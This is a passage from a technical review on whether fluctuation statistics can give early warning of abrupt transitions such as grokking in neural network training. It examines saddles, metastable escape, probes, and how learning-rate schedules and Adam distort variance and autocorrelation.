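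Beck and colleagues call this critical slowing down, and a simplified version of their model with two training examples supports the name. If the bias stays at zero, the loss flattens as the ratio approaches 1/2, with the curvature at the weight's resting value falling from 0.157 at a ratio of 0.4 to 0.011 at 0.49 and 0.0010 at 0.499. However, the curvature is also proportional to the exponential of the bias, and the bias keeps getting more negative in every run. Recovery therefore slows throughout training whether or not the ratio is near 1/2, so a lengthening relaxation time within one run would be a poor early warning.

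The control parameter here is a fixed property of the data. A run with a ratio of 0.48 stays at 0.48 throughout training, so it never approaches the critical point. The theory can explain why some training sets lead to long delays, but it doesn't imply that anything changes shortly before a particular network generalises. The same applies to linear regression, including Gross and colleagues' networks, where the threshold is one weight per example.

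In *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models*, Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues (2026) also studied a critical point set by the data. They trained diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise, on configurations of a physical system that could be placed at any distance from its critical point. At the critical point, where fluctuations extend across the entire system, the number of steps needed to train a model with one linear layer grew as the square of the system's length L.

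Long waves in the data slow training because their very large variance makes the loss steep along the weights that process them. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, as it does at the edge of stability, so the network learns everything else slowly. At the critical point, a wave of ordinary length takes about L²/79 steps to learn, which is about 5 steps for L = 20 and 507 for L = 200. This mechanism is nearly the opposite of softening, since it depends on a steep direction and does not require any direction to flatten.

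Adding a second linear layer reduced the growth in training time from L² to log L, although the data were just as critical. Well-tuned momentum reduced it from L² to L. How slowly a network trains near a critical point therefore depends on its design and the optimiser as well as on the data.

### A critical point in training time

In Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, the control parameter is training time itself, which is what an early warning needs. Their simplest model has a single adjustable threshold b. Positive examples lie above a value e, negative ones lie below −e, and the classifier makes no errors on unseen examples once b is between the two. Without regularisation, gradient descent gives

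b(t) = a + (b(0) − a)·exp(−t),

where a is the average of the training inputs. With e = 1, a = 0.7 and a starting threshold of 21, the test error reaches zero at t = 4.21. Just before that, it falls in proportion to the time left, so the critical exponent is 1. In a second model, with examples spread evenly through two balls in D dimensions, the exponent is (D + 1)/2. The transition is perfectly sharp because Žunkovič and Ilievski calculate the error over an infinite number of test examples.

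Yet recovery doesn't slow down. If we displace b at any time, the displacement decays as exp(−t), because the loss is quadratic, with the same curvature everywhere. Constant noise would give the same variance and autocorrelation before, during and after the transition. The test error changes abruptly only because b crosses the edge of the region that contains examples, and nothing happens to the loss there. So even an exactly solved phase transition in training time, with known exponents, can occur without critical slowing down.

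The model also shows that a long delay is not evidence of slow recovery. The closer a is to e, the closer b has to come to its final value before it crosses the edge. Raising a from 0.7 to 0.97 and then to 0.997 delays the transition from 4.21 to 6.5 and then 8.8, and the delay grows without bound as a approaches e. The relaxation time is 1 in all three cases.

These models differ greatly from real networks. Typical training sets don't produce grokking in them, and the examples with a long delay use training points shifted away from the boundary. Žunkovič and Ilievski also trained a more complex model to predict a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed local rule. The ball model reproduced the more complex model's exponent and range of delays only qualitatively.

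### When runs jump at different times

Suppose accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 in every run, but at a different step in each. If w is the share of runs that have jumped, the average accuracy is w and the variance between runs is w(1 − w). The variance peaks at 0.25, when half of the runs have jumped. The table assumes that the jump times are normally distributed, with a mean of 5,000 steps and a standard deviation of 500 steps.

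| Step | Share of runs that have jumped | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 4,000 | 2.3% | 0.022 |
| 4,500 | 15.9% | 0.133 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5,500 | 84.1% | 0.133 |

Accuracy is constant in each run until it jumps, so the variance between runs begins to rise only when the earliest runs jump. It then rises smoothly for more than 1,000 steps before the average run jumps, and Kendall's tau over that period would be 1. There is no critical point or slowing down, and an observer of a single run would see no warning.

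The objection applies beyond accuracy to any quantity that changes from A to B at different times in different runs. At any point in training, the variance between runs is the average of the variances within two groups, the runs that have changed and the runs that haven't, plus w(1 − w)(B − A)², where w is the fraction that have changed. Only the variance among runs that haven't changed could contain a warning.

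Researchers can separate the two contributions in several ways. If the average accuracy across runs is w, the variance between runs can be at most w(1 − w). Dividing the measured variance by this maximum gives 1 if every run has an accuracy of 0 or 1, and less if some runs have intermediate values. Researchers can also exclude each run as soon as it starts to improve, and check whether the variance among the remaining runs still rises. The threshold for exclusion has to be low, or runs partway through a gradual transition will produce the rise.

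Aligning runs by the time of their own transition is a stronger test. If variance between runs reflects only differences in when they jump, the aligned runs should show flat variance until the transition. The test can't forecast a transition, because it requires knowing when each run made its own, but it can show whether there was an early-warning signal to detect.

The most direct test is to save a network on the plateau and continue training many copies of it on different batches. Ignashin and colleagues also used copies of one network, to measure fluctuations along steep directions. If all the copies jump at nearly the same step, the saved weights had already determined the timing, and the spread between ordinary runs came from their different histories. If they jump at very different steps, noise after the save affects the timing. A researcher could also give half of the copies the same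 small push and compare response with variance, which would test the fluctuation-response relation directly.

### Percolation and relative variance

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, build this kind of mixture into their theory. In percolation, isolated points join into larger clusters as links form between them. Here the points are parts of a network with the same structure, such as the hidden units of one layer. Two units with identical weights affect the output in the same way, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical. As two units become more alike, the gradient noise acting on the difference between their weights fades, so SGD can trap them together. As training continues, units merge into clusters and the network behaves like a simpler one.

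Their order parameter is the share of all units in the largest cluster. They divide its variance between runs by the square of its average, which gives the relative variance. If n equal clusters merge at once, the largest cluster becomes n times as big. With a share w of the runs past the merger, the relative variance is

w(1 − w)(n − 1)² / (1 + w(n − 1))².

It peaks at w = 1/(n + 1), with a height of (n − 1)²/(4n). When two clusters merge, the peak height is 1/8, reached when a third of the runs have merged. The height doesn't depend on the number of units, so it doesn't grow with system size, whereas a susceptibility would at a critical point.

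The derivation assumes that each run is in one of two states, so a peak of the predicted height confirms that the runs merged at different times, but it isn't evidence that they became less stable before merging. Ramachandran and Sra use the peaks mainly to locate mergers, and the assumption is reasonable for that purpose.

Relative variance would be especially misleading as an early warning. In arithmetic modulo 97, accuracy rises from about 1/97, the level of guessing, to 1, so n is 97. The formula gives a peak of about 24 when only one run in 98 has jumped and the ordinary variance is about 0.01. With the distribution of jumps in the table above, this happens around step 3,840, more than 1,100 steps before the average run jumps.

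The theory also predicts a series of peaks. If clusters merge in pairs at a rate that doesn't depend on their size, each merger should eventually come at about twice the training time of the one before. In a toy model with six units, the ratio between merger times was about 2.00, although the prediction for so few units is 2.5. A second experiment used 32 seeds to compare a network shaped like a binary tree with a flat layer of the same units. The tree's first peak had the predicted height of 1/8 at w = 1/3. At 32 units, the tree merged into a single cluster in 47% of seeds, while the flat layer ended with two clusters that had grown one unit at a time. This is good evidence that a network's structure affects how its units merge.

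The test on grokking is less direct. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, Ramachandran and Sra replaced cluster size with effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. The relative variance of effective rank peaked at epochs 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000, shortly before accuracy on unseen examples rose. Each peak after the first came at about 2.1 times the epoch of the previous one. Artificial series with the same frequencies but scrambled timing produced such a pattern at most 0.1% of the time, so the pattern is probably not random.

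Three peaks give only two ratios, and the theory allows other spacings. It predicts mergers at equal intervals when weight decay determines their timing, as seen in the tree. The transformer also trained with weight decay, yet its peaks were spaced by a constant ratio. Effective rank can be used to find when peaks occur, but not to test their predicted height. Similar series of peaks appeared in networks trained on tables and images, so they don't seem to be specific to grokking. Ramachandran and Sra don't claim that the mergers are the only cause of the transition.

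If the mergers do prepare the network for grokking, a drop in effective rank within a single run might be a more useful warning than the variance between runs. A fair test would need to include runs that never grok.

### Peaks in other quantities

Other studies measure variation inside one network. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits and built a graph by linking neurons whose activity was strongly correlated. The graph's susceptibility peaked around iteration 100, when a large connected group formed. By then the average loss had already fallen from above 2.2 to below 0.4, so the peak came too late to serve as an early warning of that drop.

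Liu and Wang call this a continuous phase transition, and the largest connected group grew in proportion to the number of neurons. However, the transition gradually faded in larger networks. A real critical point should become sharper as the system grows, so the fading is fairly strong evidence against extending their interpretation to large networks.

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, carried out a proper size test, but on texts from one model rather than on separate training runs. A language model chooses each next word at random from its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. They generated many texts with a 160-million-weight model and calculated the variance of the share of words that were proper nouns, multiplied by the text length N.

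In the fully trained model, this quantity levelled off as N increased at temperatures above about 1, and grew in proportion to N at lower temperatures. Part of that growth may come from a mixture of different repetitive texts. At low temperatures the model falls into loops, some of which contain a name and so keep a high share of proper nouns however long the text becomes, while others contain no names. Near a temperature of 1, correlations between distant words decayed as a power of the distance, which is better evidence for a critical point.

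The pattern was absent at training steps 0 and 16, developed gradually, and closely resembled its final form from about step 128. At a temperature of 0.6, the quantity was nearly independent of text length until about step 100, then began to grow with it. So a statistic based on fluctuations can be used to detect an early change in what a language model has learned. But the control parameter is the temperature, which a researcher chooses when generating text. The training step only determines whether the critical point exists. Nakaishi and colleagues detected the change as it happened and did not test whether the statistic rises before some other transition.

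The variance of solution length might also peak during training. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. In three systems, the largest of which was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, correct solutions became shorter while the success rate rose quickly, then longer while it rose slowly. If problems passed this turning point at different times, the variance could peak around it merely because short and long solutions coexisted.

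Their interventions come closer to measuring susceptibility, because they perturbed the model and observed its response. Briefly training the model on its own correct solutions around the turning point improved its later results, especially when it had many attempts at each problem. The same training at step 400 sharply reduced performance, and further reinforcement learning only restored its earlier level. The response clearly depended on timing, but two time points can't show whether susceptibility rose before the turning point. The turning point is also hard to recognise until solutions have started to lengthen again.

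### Susceptibilities in singular learning theory

In 2025, Baker, Wang, Hoogland and Murfet proposed a way to estimate susceptibility without retraining the network. The method comes from singular learning theory, as does the local learning coefficient, and it samples nearby weights with the same kind of noise and penalty used for that coefficient. Susceptibility here is the response to a small change in the data, such as a slightly larger share of computer code.

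Let D be the loss on the new kind of data minus the loss on the original data, for a given set of weights. Mixing in a small fraction f of the new data changes the loss by fD. By the fluctuation-response relation, the average of any chosen quantity q then changes at a rate of

−(covariance of q and D) / T.

Researchers can estimate this covariance from the sampled weights. They can also choose a q that depends on a single attention head to measure how strongly that head responds to a particular kind of data.

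In principle, this avoids two of the problems with ordinary training fluctuations. The researcher sets the noise strength, so it doesn't weaken as the loss flattens. All the samples also start from one network, so they don't mix runs that jumped at different times. For a direction with curvature h, the response to a push is 1/(h + k), where k is the curvature that the penalty adds. With k = 0.1, a fall in h from 1 to 0.01 raises the response from 0.9 to 9.1. Without the penalty it would rise from 1 to 100, so a strong penalty could hide much of the signal. A weak penalty makes sampling slow in flat directions, and the estimate may be wrong because the samples haven't reached equilibrium. The signal would also be missing if either q or D hardly changed along the softening direction.

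There seems to be no published evidence that these susceptibilities rise before a training transition. A test could follow the same plan as for the local learning coefficient, measuring the susceptibilities at closely spaced checkpoints while induction heads form. One-layer transformers would be a useful control because an induction head normally depends on an attention head in an earlier layer. A rise would not be a warning if it also occurred in the one-layer networks or began only after copying had improved.

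## Transitions that need no loss of stability just beforehand

Critical slowing down can warn of a transition only if the current state is losing stability, and abrupt changes can happen in other ways. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides tipping points into three kinds by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a changing condition destroys or destabilises the resting state, as in the fold. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the resting state also stays stable, but it moves faster than the system can follow. Ashwin and colleagues point out that the last two kinds can happen without any change in stability, so there is no reason to expect statistics based on slowing down to predict them.

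A neural network may also have lost stability thousands of steps before a transition and have been moving away from its old state since then. Or it may have been improving steadily in a way that accuracy and loss did not show.

### A resting state that moves too fast

Suppose that a minimum of the loss moves by a constant c per step while its curvature h stays the same. With a learning rate of r, SGD closes a fraction rh of the gap at each step, so the weights eventually trail the minimum by c/(rh). If r and h are both 0.1 and the minimum moves by 0.001 per step, the weights lag 0.1 behind. The network tips if this lag takes the weights out of the region from which they would return to the minimum.

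A slightly faster change in conditions can be enough to cause a transition. In one of Ashwin and colleagues' climate simulations, the temperature recovered when conditions moved between two settings at one speed, but ran away when they moved between the same settings about 6% faster.

Because the curvature is constant, the fluctuations around the lagging position have the same variance and autocorrelation however fast the minimum moves. The lag itself would be a better warning, and a researcher could estimate it by copying the network, holding fixed whatever is moving the minimum, and measuring how far the copy travels before it settles.

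Critical slowing down reappears in some cases where the speed rises gradually. A fold that moves at speed c without changing shape behaves like a stationary fold with m − c in place of m. If m = 1, raising the speed from 0 to 0.75 lowers the recovery rate from 2 to 1. Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work in such cases. In training, a minimum could move because the mix of data changes or because other parts of the network are learning. None of the studies above measured whether the weights fall behind a moving minimum.

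### Escape over a barrier

A metastable state is stable against small disturbances, and a system leaves it only when noise carries it over a barrier. The average wait depends exponentially on the height of the barrier relative to the strength of the noise, or temperature:

log of the waiting time = constant + barrier / temperature.

Under SGD, the temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The logarithm of the waiting time before the transition should therefore increase linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate.

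Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested this in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, using three-layer linear networks with 170 weights. The task had two features, one slightly weaker than the other. A penalty on weight size, which acts much like weight decay, creates the trap. If the penalty is strong enough, the network drops the weaker feature. After the penalty is relaxed, a state with both features exists again, but the state without the weaker one remains stable against small disturbances.

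Networks deliberately placed in this trap took about 5,500 epochs of continued training to learn the missing feature, and then learned it abruptly. Networks that started with neither feature took over 10,000 epochs and learned both in two stages. Networks with ordinary random starting weights needed only about 10 epochs.

To test the exponential law, Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds for each. A straight line explained 99.1% of the variation in the logarithm of the escape time. This is decent evidence for the law, but weaker than it looks, because a straight line would still explain 91% at the same five rates if escape times were simply proportional to the inverse of the learning rate. They used a batch size of 64 throughout, so the predicted effect of batch size remains untested.

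The slope of the line gives an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. Ersoy and Wiesner put the barrier along the easiest path at only about 0.003, and attribute the difference to the shape of the loss in the many other directions. But their formula multiplies the correction for this shape by the temperature, so dividing by the temperature leaves a constant, which can shift the line up or down but cannot make it steeper.

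The temperature scale seems a more likely cause. It was estimated from the gradient noise summed over all directions, but only noise along the escape route helps a network over the barrier. Overestimating the temperature inflates the barrier by the same factor. The figure of 0.003 is also doubtful. At the stated settings, the paper's equations give a barrier of about 0.028. They also give the trapped state a slightly lower loss than the state labelled the global minimum.

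The study shows that a trap can produce a long delay and a sudden jump, but it's much less clear that grokking networks are in such a trap. Grokking normally starts from random weights, and the randomly initialised networks in this study did not get stuck. The run that most resembles grokking used 25 training examples, and its test error fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs. Its batch size was 64, so unless the batches contained repeats, each one included the whole training set and there was no gradient noise to drive an escape. Notsawo and colleagues also observed grokking while training on all the examples at every step, so noise-driven escape can't be the only cause.

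When noise carries a network over a barrier, and neither the barrier nor the noise changes beforehand, the network's fluctuations give no warning because their statistics stay the same throughout the wait. The network's chance of escaping in the next 1,000 steps is no higher after a long wait than after a short one. Variance and autocorrelation rise only during the escape itself, which is fast. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013), the wait for a displacement of a given size grows exponentially with the square of that size, while the duration of the successful excursion grows only with the logarithm of the size.

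Boettiger and Hastings were replying to J. M. Drake, who had suggested using a rise in variance and autocorrelation to forecast chance transitions. They simulated a system with a single stable state and selected the records in which it strayed by chance about 3.6 standard deviations from that state. Both statistics tended to rise before these excursions too, although the system had no other stable state to switch to.

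*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) reports that records of systems that switched state by chance are more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than records of systems that did not switch, even when the same unchanging process produced both. A study of grokking that included only the runs that grokked, each cut off just before the jump, could therefore find a warning signal where none exists.

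*Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, found no consistent warning in simulations where strong but constant noise caused a switch between states. It treats separately the case of noise that grows over time, which raises variance but not autocorrelation.

*Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) notes that many abrupt transitions resemble first-order phase transitions, while the usual warning signs belong to second-order ones, in which the order parameter changes continuously. The paper tries to reconcile the two through spinodal instabilities, where a metastable state loses its barrier and becomes unstable. Recovery slows as the system approaches such a point, so a shrinking barrier could give a warning.

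The warning may be too weak to be useful, because the average wait for an escape falls much faster than the variance rises. In the fold, the barrier height is 4m√m/3. With noise of strength s = 0.5, lowering m from 1 to 0.64 cuts the average wait from about 135,000 time units to about 900 but raises the variance by only 25%. Many systems would switch before anyone could detect the rise in variance. In Ersoy and Wiesner's networks, the barrier depends on the penalty, which stayed fixed during each escape, so their experiments don't test this case.

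### Leaving a saddle

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in at least one other. A network near a saddle is already unstable, but it can stay there for a long time because the gradient is small.

Along the falling direction, a displacement x follows dx/dt = gx plus noise of strength s, where g is positive. The noise adds variance at the rate s², as in the fold. But the slope now amplifies the existing variance, at the rate 2g, instead of removing it. For copies that all start exactly at the saddle,

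variance = s²(e^(2gt) − 1) / (2g).

If g = 0.001 per step, the variance is about 111 s² after 100 steps, 3,190 s² after 1,000 and 201,000 s² after 3,000. The correlation between successive values also rises towards 1. Both statistics rise as they would before a fold, but the curvature stays at −g. Rising variance therefore need not mean that instability is approaching, although it could still be a useful warning of a visible change.

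This variance is between copies. A single run moves away from the saddle along a smooth exponential curve, and detrending would remove most of that movement.

Even a network with just two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab has a saddle. If the network is trained to multiply by 1, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2 and the saddle is at a = b = 0. If both weights start at 0.001 and follow the negative gradient without noise, they at first grow in proportion to e^t. By t = 4 they are 55 times their initial size, but the loss is only 0.6% lower and the curvature along their path has only risen from −1 to −0.99. Nearly three quarters of the total fall in the loss occurs between t = 6 and t = 8.

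Slightly changing the weights in a copy of the network, then training it alongside the original, distinguishes a saddle from a weakening minimum. Near a saddle, the difference between the two networks' weights grows if the change has a component along the direction in which the loss falls.

A minimum can also turn into a saddle during training. Ashwin and colleagues mention that tipping may come late when a system passes slowly through a bifurcation. If the growth rate of a displacement rises steadily from −g to g, the displacement shrinks until the rate reaches zero, then takes just as long to return to its original size. Recovery would be slowest around the bifurcation, perhaps thousands of steps before any visible change, so a researcher who examined only the end of the plateau would miss this slowdown.

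### A bifurcation thousands of steps before grokking

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, argues that grokking follows a bifurcation after a delay of this kind. The evidence comes from a probe, a separate model of the network's hidden states, which are the values the network computes internally for each input. The probe is a Gaussian mixture, which represents them as K round clusters of equal width. It learns the clusters' centres and their precision p, the inverse of their variance.

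When the clusters are wide compared with the spread of the hidden states, the best place for every centre is the mean. Yang calculates the curvature of the probe's loss at this point. For moving the centres apart along a principal axis on which the hidden states have variance u, the curvature is

(p/K)(1 − pu).

Stability first reaches zero along the axis with the greatest variance, at a critical precision of 1/λmax(Cov z), where λmax(Cov z) is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the hidden states z. If the greatest variance is 50, the critical precision is 0.02. Above the critical precision, the centres separate in a pitchfork bifurcation.

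Yang trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using all the training examples at every step. With a weight decay of 1, the precision crossed its critical value at step 37 on average. The networks fitted their training examples at about step 250 and grokked at about step 8,900. Across 15 runs with five settings, every crossing came between steps 34 and 60. Yang concludes that the networks become eligible to grok within about 40 steps and then spend thousands of steps leaving a saddle.

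To test what controls the delay, Yang varied the weight decay, with three seeds at each value.

| Weight decay | Average steps to grokking | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 |

The fitted escape time varies as the weight decay to the power −1.23. Yang describes the fit as within about 10% everywhere, but it is 26% too low at a weight decay of 0.2 and 16% too low at 0.7. The power law still fits much better than the exponential form Yang derives for escape over a barrier, which is 40% too low at 0.1. These runs also had no gradient noise, so a steady drift is a more natural explanation than escape over a barrier. The sweep is good evidence that weight decay sets the length of the delay in this task.

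In the control without weight decay, none of the three runs grokked within 50,000 steps. The control was too short to support Yang's conclusion that escape requires weight decay. According to the fitted power law, any run with a weight decay below about 0.25 would also fail to grok in 50,000 steps, and the runs at 0.1 needed almost three times as long. In Yang's drift equation, the growth rate also stays positive when weight decay is zero, which implies that the network would eventually escape.

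The curvature that reaches zero is that of the probe's loss as a function of the cluster centres, not that of the network's own loss. The probe has no effect on the network's training. When Yang changed the number of clusters from 2 to 50, the network grokked at the same step, and the critical precision stayed the same to six decimal places. When the curvature reaches zero, the hidden states have spread out enough, relative to the width of the clusters, for separate centres to describe them better. This doesn't show that the network has lost a stable state or that its weights are near a saddle.

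The crossing time also depends on the probe's starting precision, which Yang chose by hand. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same starting value was already above the critical precision, so there was no crossing to observe.

The crossing also does not predict grokking. It occurred just as early in the control runs, which ended with a higher average ratio of precision to critical precision than any group that grokked. Runs that trained on half of the examples crossed latest, at about step 54, yet grokked earliest, at about step 1,250. Changing the weight decay barely moved the crossing. So although Yang says that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when a network will grok, within the sweep the prediction comes from the weight decay, which a researcher knows before training starts.

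A direct test would measure the curvature of the network's own loss along the direction in which the weights later move, or perturb copies of the network during the plateau.

The paper's title refers to another experiment, on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states down into many features, ideally with only a few active at once. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. Features that scored in the top tenth at step 1,000 averaged 0.82 at step 20,000, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. The correlation between early and final scores was close to zero until the bifurcation, which Yang places at step 261, and reached 0.41 by step 1,000. The early scores therefore help predict which features will end up with high scores, but they don't give advance warning of the bifurcation.

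Yang also proposes the ratio as a general health check for training. In two image networks trained with altered settings, the ratio departed from its normal course at epoch 2. In one of them, a measure of accuracy departed from its own normal course about eight epochs later. One network ended up worse than normal and the other better, so an early departure didn't indicate whether the change was harmful. Yang ran each setting with only one seed and chose the thresholds afterwards.

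### Progress that accuracy and loss do not show

An older explanation of sudden learning is that the network improves gradually but the usual measurements don't show it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) studies networks learning to tell whether a few relevant bits of the input contain an odd number of ones. The loss stays near chance level for a long time and then drops. But the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, so the network gradually gives them more weight during the plateau.

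Nanda and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their transformer, trained on modular addition, had learned to represent numbers as waves and add them with trigonometric identities. They measured how well it performed using only the frequencies this method needs, and this score improved during the plateau, before ordinary test performance did. Grokking came later, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

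If this is how a transition happens, the average of the right quantity changes beforehand, but the fluctuations need not. Examples are the network with two weights and Žunkovič and Ilievski's solvable model of grokking, in which recovery never slows. The right quantity is hard to find. Nanda and colleagues found theirs by reverse-engineering a network that had already grokked, which doesn't help when a task's solution is unknown.

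Some jumps may come from the choice of metric. Accuracy on whole SCAN commands exaggerates small changes in accuracy on single actions. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that similar effects make some abilities seem to appear suddenly. They compared models of different sizes, but their argument also applies to steps within one training run.

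Later work suggests that the choice of metric explains only some of these jumps. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models do no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. Grokking also seems to be more than an effect of the metric. In Yang's runs, the scatter among hidden states for the same answer, which is a continuous measure, fell about 20,000-fold within a few hundred steps. A gradual process can still end in a real jump, as exponential growth away from a saddle does.

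### Expected statistics and evidence

The table assumes constant gradient noise and independent batches.

| Type of transition | Expected statistics | Evidence in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation ahead, such as a fold | Recovery slows; variance and autocorrelation rise | No direct measurement of slower recovery before grokking or induction heads |
| Noise-induced, fixed barrier | No trend until the escape itself; average wait grows exponentially with batch size over learning rate | Ersoy and Wiesner, in small linear networks placed in a trap; effect of batch size untested |
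| Noise-induced, shrinking barrier | Variance and autocorrelation rise, but escape may come first | Not tested |
| Rate-induced | Growing lag behind a moving minimum; fluctuations may not change | Not tested |
| Escape from a saddle, including after an earlier bifurcation | Variance between copies grows; pushed copies move apart; curvature is already negative | Yang's long delays are compatible with it, but the probe doesn't measure the network's own stability |
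| Gradual hidden progress | Steady trend in the right quantity; fluctuations may not change | Barak and colleagues on parity; Nanda and colleagues on modular addition |
| Jump created by the metric | Abrupt change in accuracy, smooth change in a continuous measure | Schaeffer and colleagues, across model sizes; unlikely to explain grokking |

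## Schedules, optimisers and drift that imitate or hide a warning

Early-warning statistics are reliable only if everything except the system's stability stays roughly constant. Training rarely meets this condition, even when a network is approaching a bifurcation. The learning rate usually follows a schedule, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) keeps adjusting itself, and the gradient noise changes as the network learns. Each of these can change variance and autocorrelation as much as a loss of stability would.

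### A cut in the learning rate

Along one direction with curvature h, gradient noise of variance v and learning rate r, SGD gives a variance of rv/(h(2 − rh)) and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − rh. Suppose h = 0.1, v = 1, and the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Learning rate | Relaxation time (steps) | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.999 |

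Recovery takes ten times as many steps, although the loss surface hasn't changed. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) uses the same model with a learning rate that can change at every step, and notes that the rate scales both the pull towards the minimum and the noise.

The theory also predicts falling variance with rising autocorrelation when a network really loses stability and its gradient noise weakens quickly enough with the curvature. In such a network, this pattern ought to count as a warning, though a researcher who expects both statistics to rise would probably dismiss it. An ordinary schedule can produce the same pattern.

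The variance also takes time to fall. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, show that after the learning rate is cut to r, the gap between the loss due to jitter and its new level shrinks as exp(−2hrn), where n is the number of steps. In the example, the variance needs about 350 steps to lose half its excess over the new level and about 2,300 to come within 10% of that level. A sliding window spreads this change out further and can make it look like a gradual trend.

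A cut in the learning rate can imitate a transition, because reducing jitter lowers the loss. Liu, Liu and their co-authors trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and varied the learning rate at the end of training. Except at very low rates, each extra 0.0001 in the final rate added about 0.011 to the validation loss. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), tenfold cuts at steps 10,200 and 15,300 moved the same kind of model into a regime with less noise and a lower loss. A sudden drop in loss right after a scheduled cut is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned something new.

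The correction for plain SGD is to divide 1 minus the autocorrelation by the learning rate. The result is the curvature, which is 0.1 in both rows of the table. Momentum and Adam need more complicated corrections.

### Other settings that move the statistics

The next table shows how other changes affect one direction whose curvature stays fixed, assuming that rh is small and the fluctuations have time to settle.

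| Change during training | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate rises | Rises | Falls |
| Batch size grows, plain SGD | Falls | Unchanged |
| Batch size and learning rate double together, plain SGD | Unchanged | Falls |
| Gradient noise grows, plain SGD | Rises | Unchanged |
| Gradient noise grows, Adam | Rises | Rises |
| Momentum increases | Rises | Rises |
| Weights shrink in a network with normalisation | Rises relative to the size of the weights | Falls |

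Many runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from zero. In the 10,000-step GPT-2 runs, the rate warmed up over the first 2,000 steps and decayed over the last 1,000, so it was constant for only 7,000. During a warm-up, rising variance can give a false alarm, while falling autocorrelation can hide a real slowdown.

The variance of the gradient noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, a relation that *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) also uses. If the learning rate and batch size both double, the network recovers from a perturbation in half as many steps but over the same number of examples. Plotting the autocorrelation against examples instead of steps would remove this false change in autocorrelation.

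*Straight to Zero* (2025) notes that the variance of the gradient at each step is known to grow during training, even at a fixed batch size. Under plain SGD, a steady autocorrelation would suggest that only the noise had changed.

This check fails under Adam, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. When noise dominates the gradient, that square root is close to the standard deviation of the noise, s, so the weight's effective learning rate is about r/s. Putting this into the SGD formulas gives a relaxation time of s/(rh) and a variance of about rs/(2h), both proportional to s. Liu, Liu and their co-authors find that the variance depends on s in the same way for a simplified version of Adam without running averages. An ordinary language-model run could therefore show rising variance and autocorrelation just because its gradients were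 getting noisier. This is a deduction from simple formulas, and it would be easy to test.

Adam's running averages also cause delays. The default settings are 0.9 for the average of the gradients and 0.999 for the average of their squares, which give memories of about 10 and 1,000 steps. Suppose the batch size quadruples, which halves s. In a direction that recovers much faster than 1,000 steps, the variance first falls towards a quarter of its old value, then rises to half of it as Adam adjusts. A window that starts just after the change would show the variance doubling. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) recommends keeping the longer memory constant in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives a conversion that would replace 0.999 with 0.996 when the batch size quadruples. This would make the false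 trend about a quarter as long but would not remove it.

Adam can also cause abrupt events. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Adam to minimise x²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. The loss fell steadily and then spiked. As the gradients shrank, so did the running average of their squares, which raised the effective learning rate past the stability limit of about 38. The gradients then grew again, but the average responded too slowly to shorten the steps in time to prevent the spike. Swings that grow before a sudden jump in the loss can therefore come from the optimiser alone.

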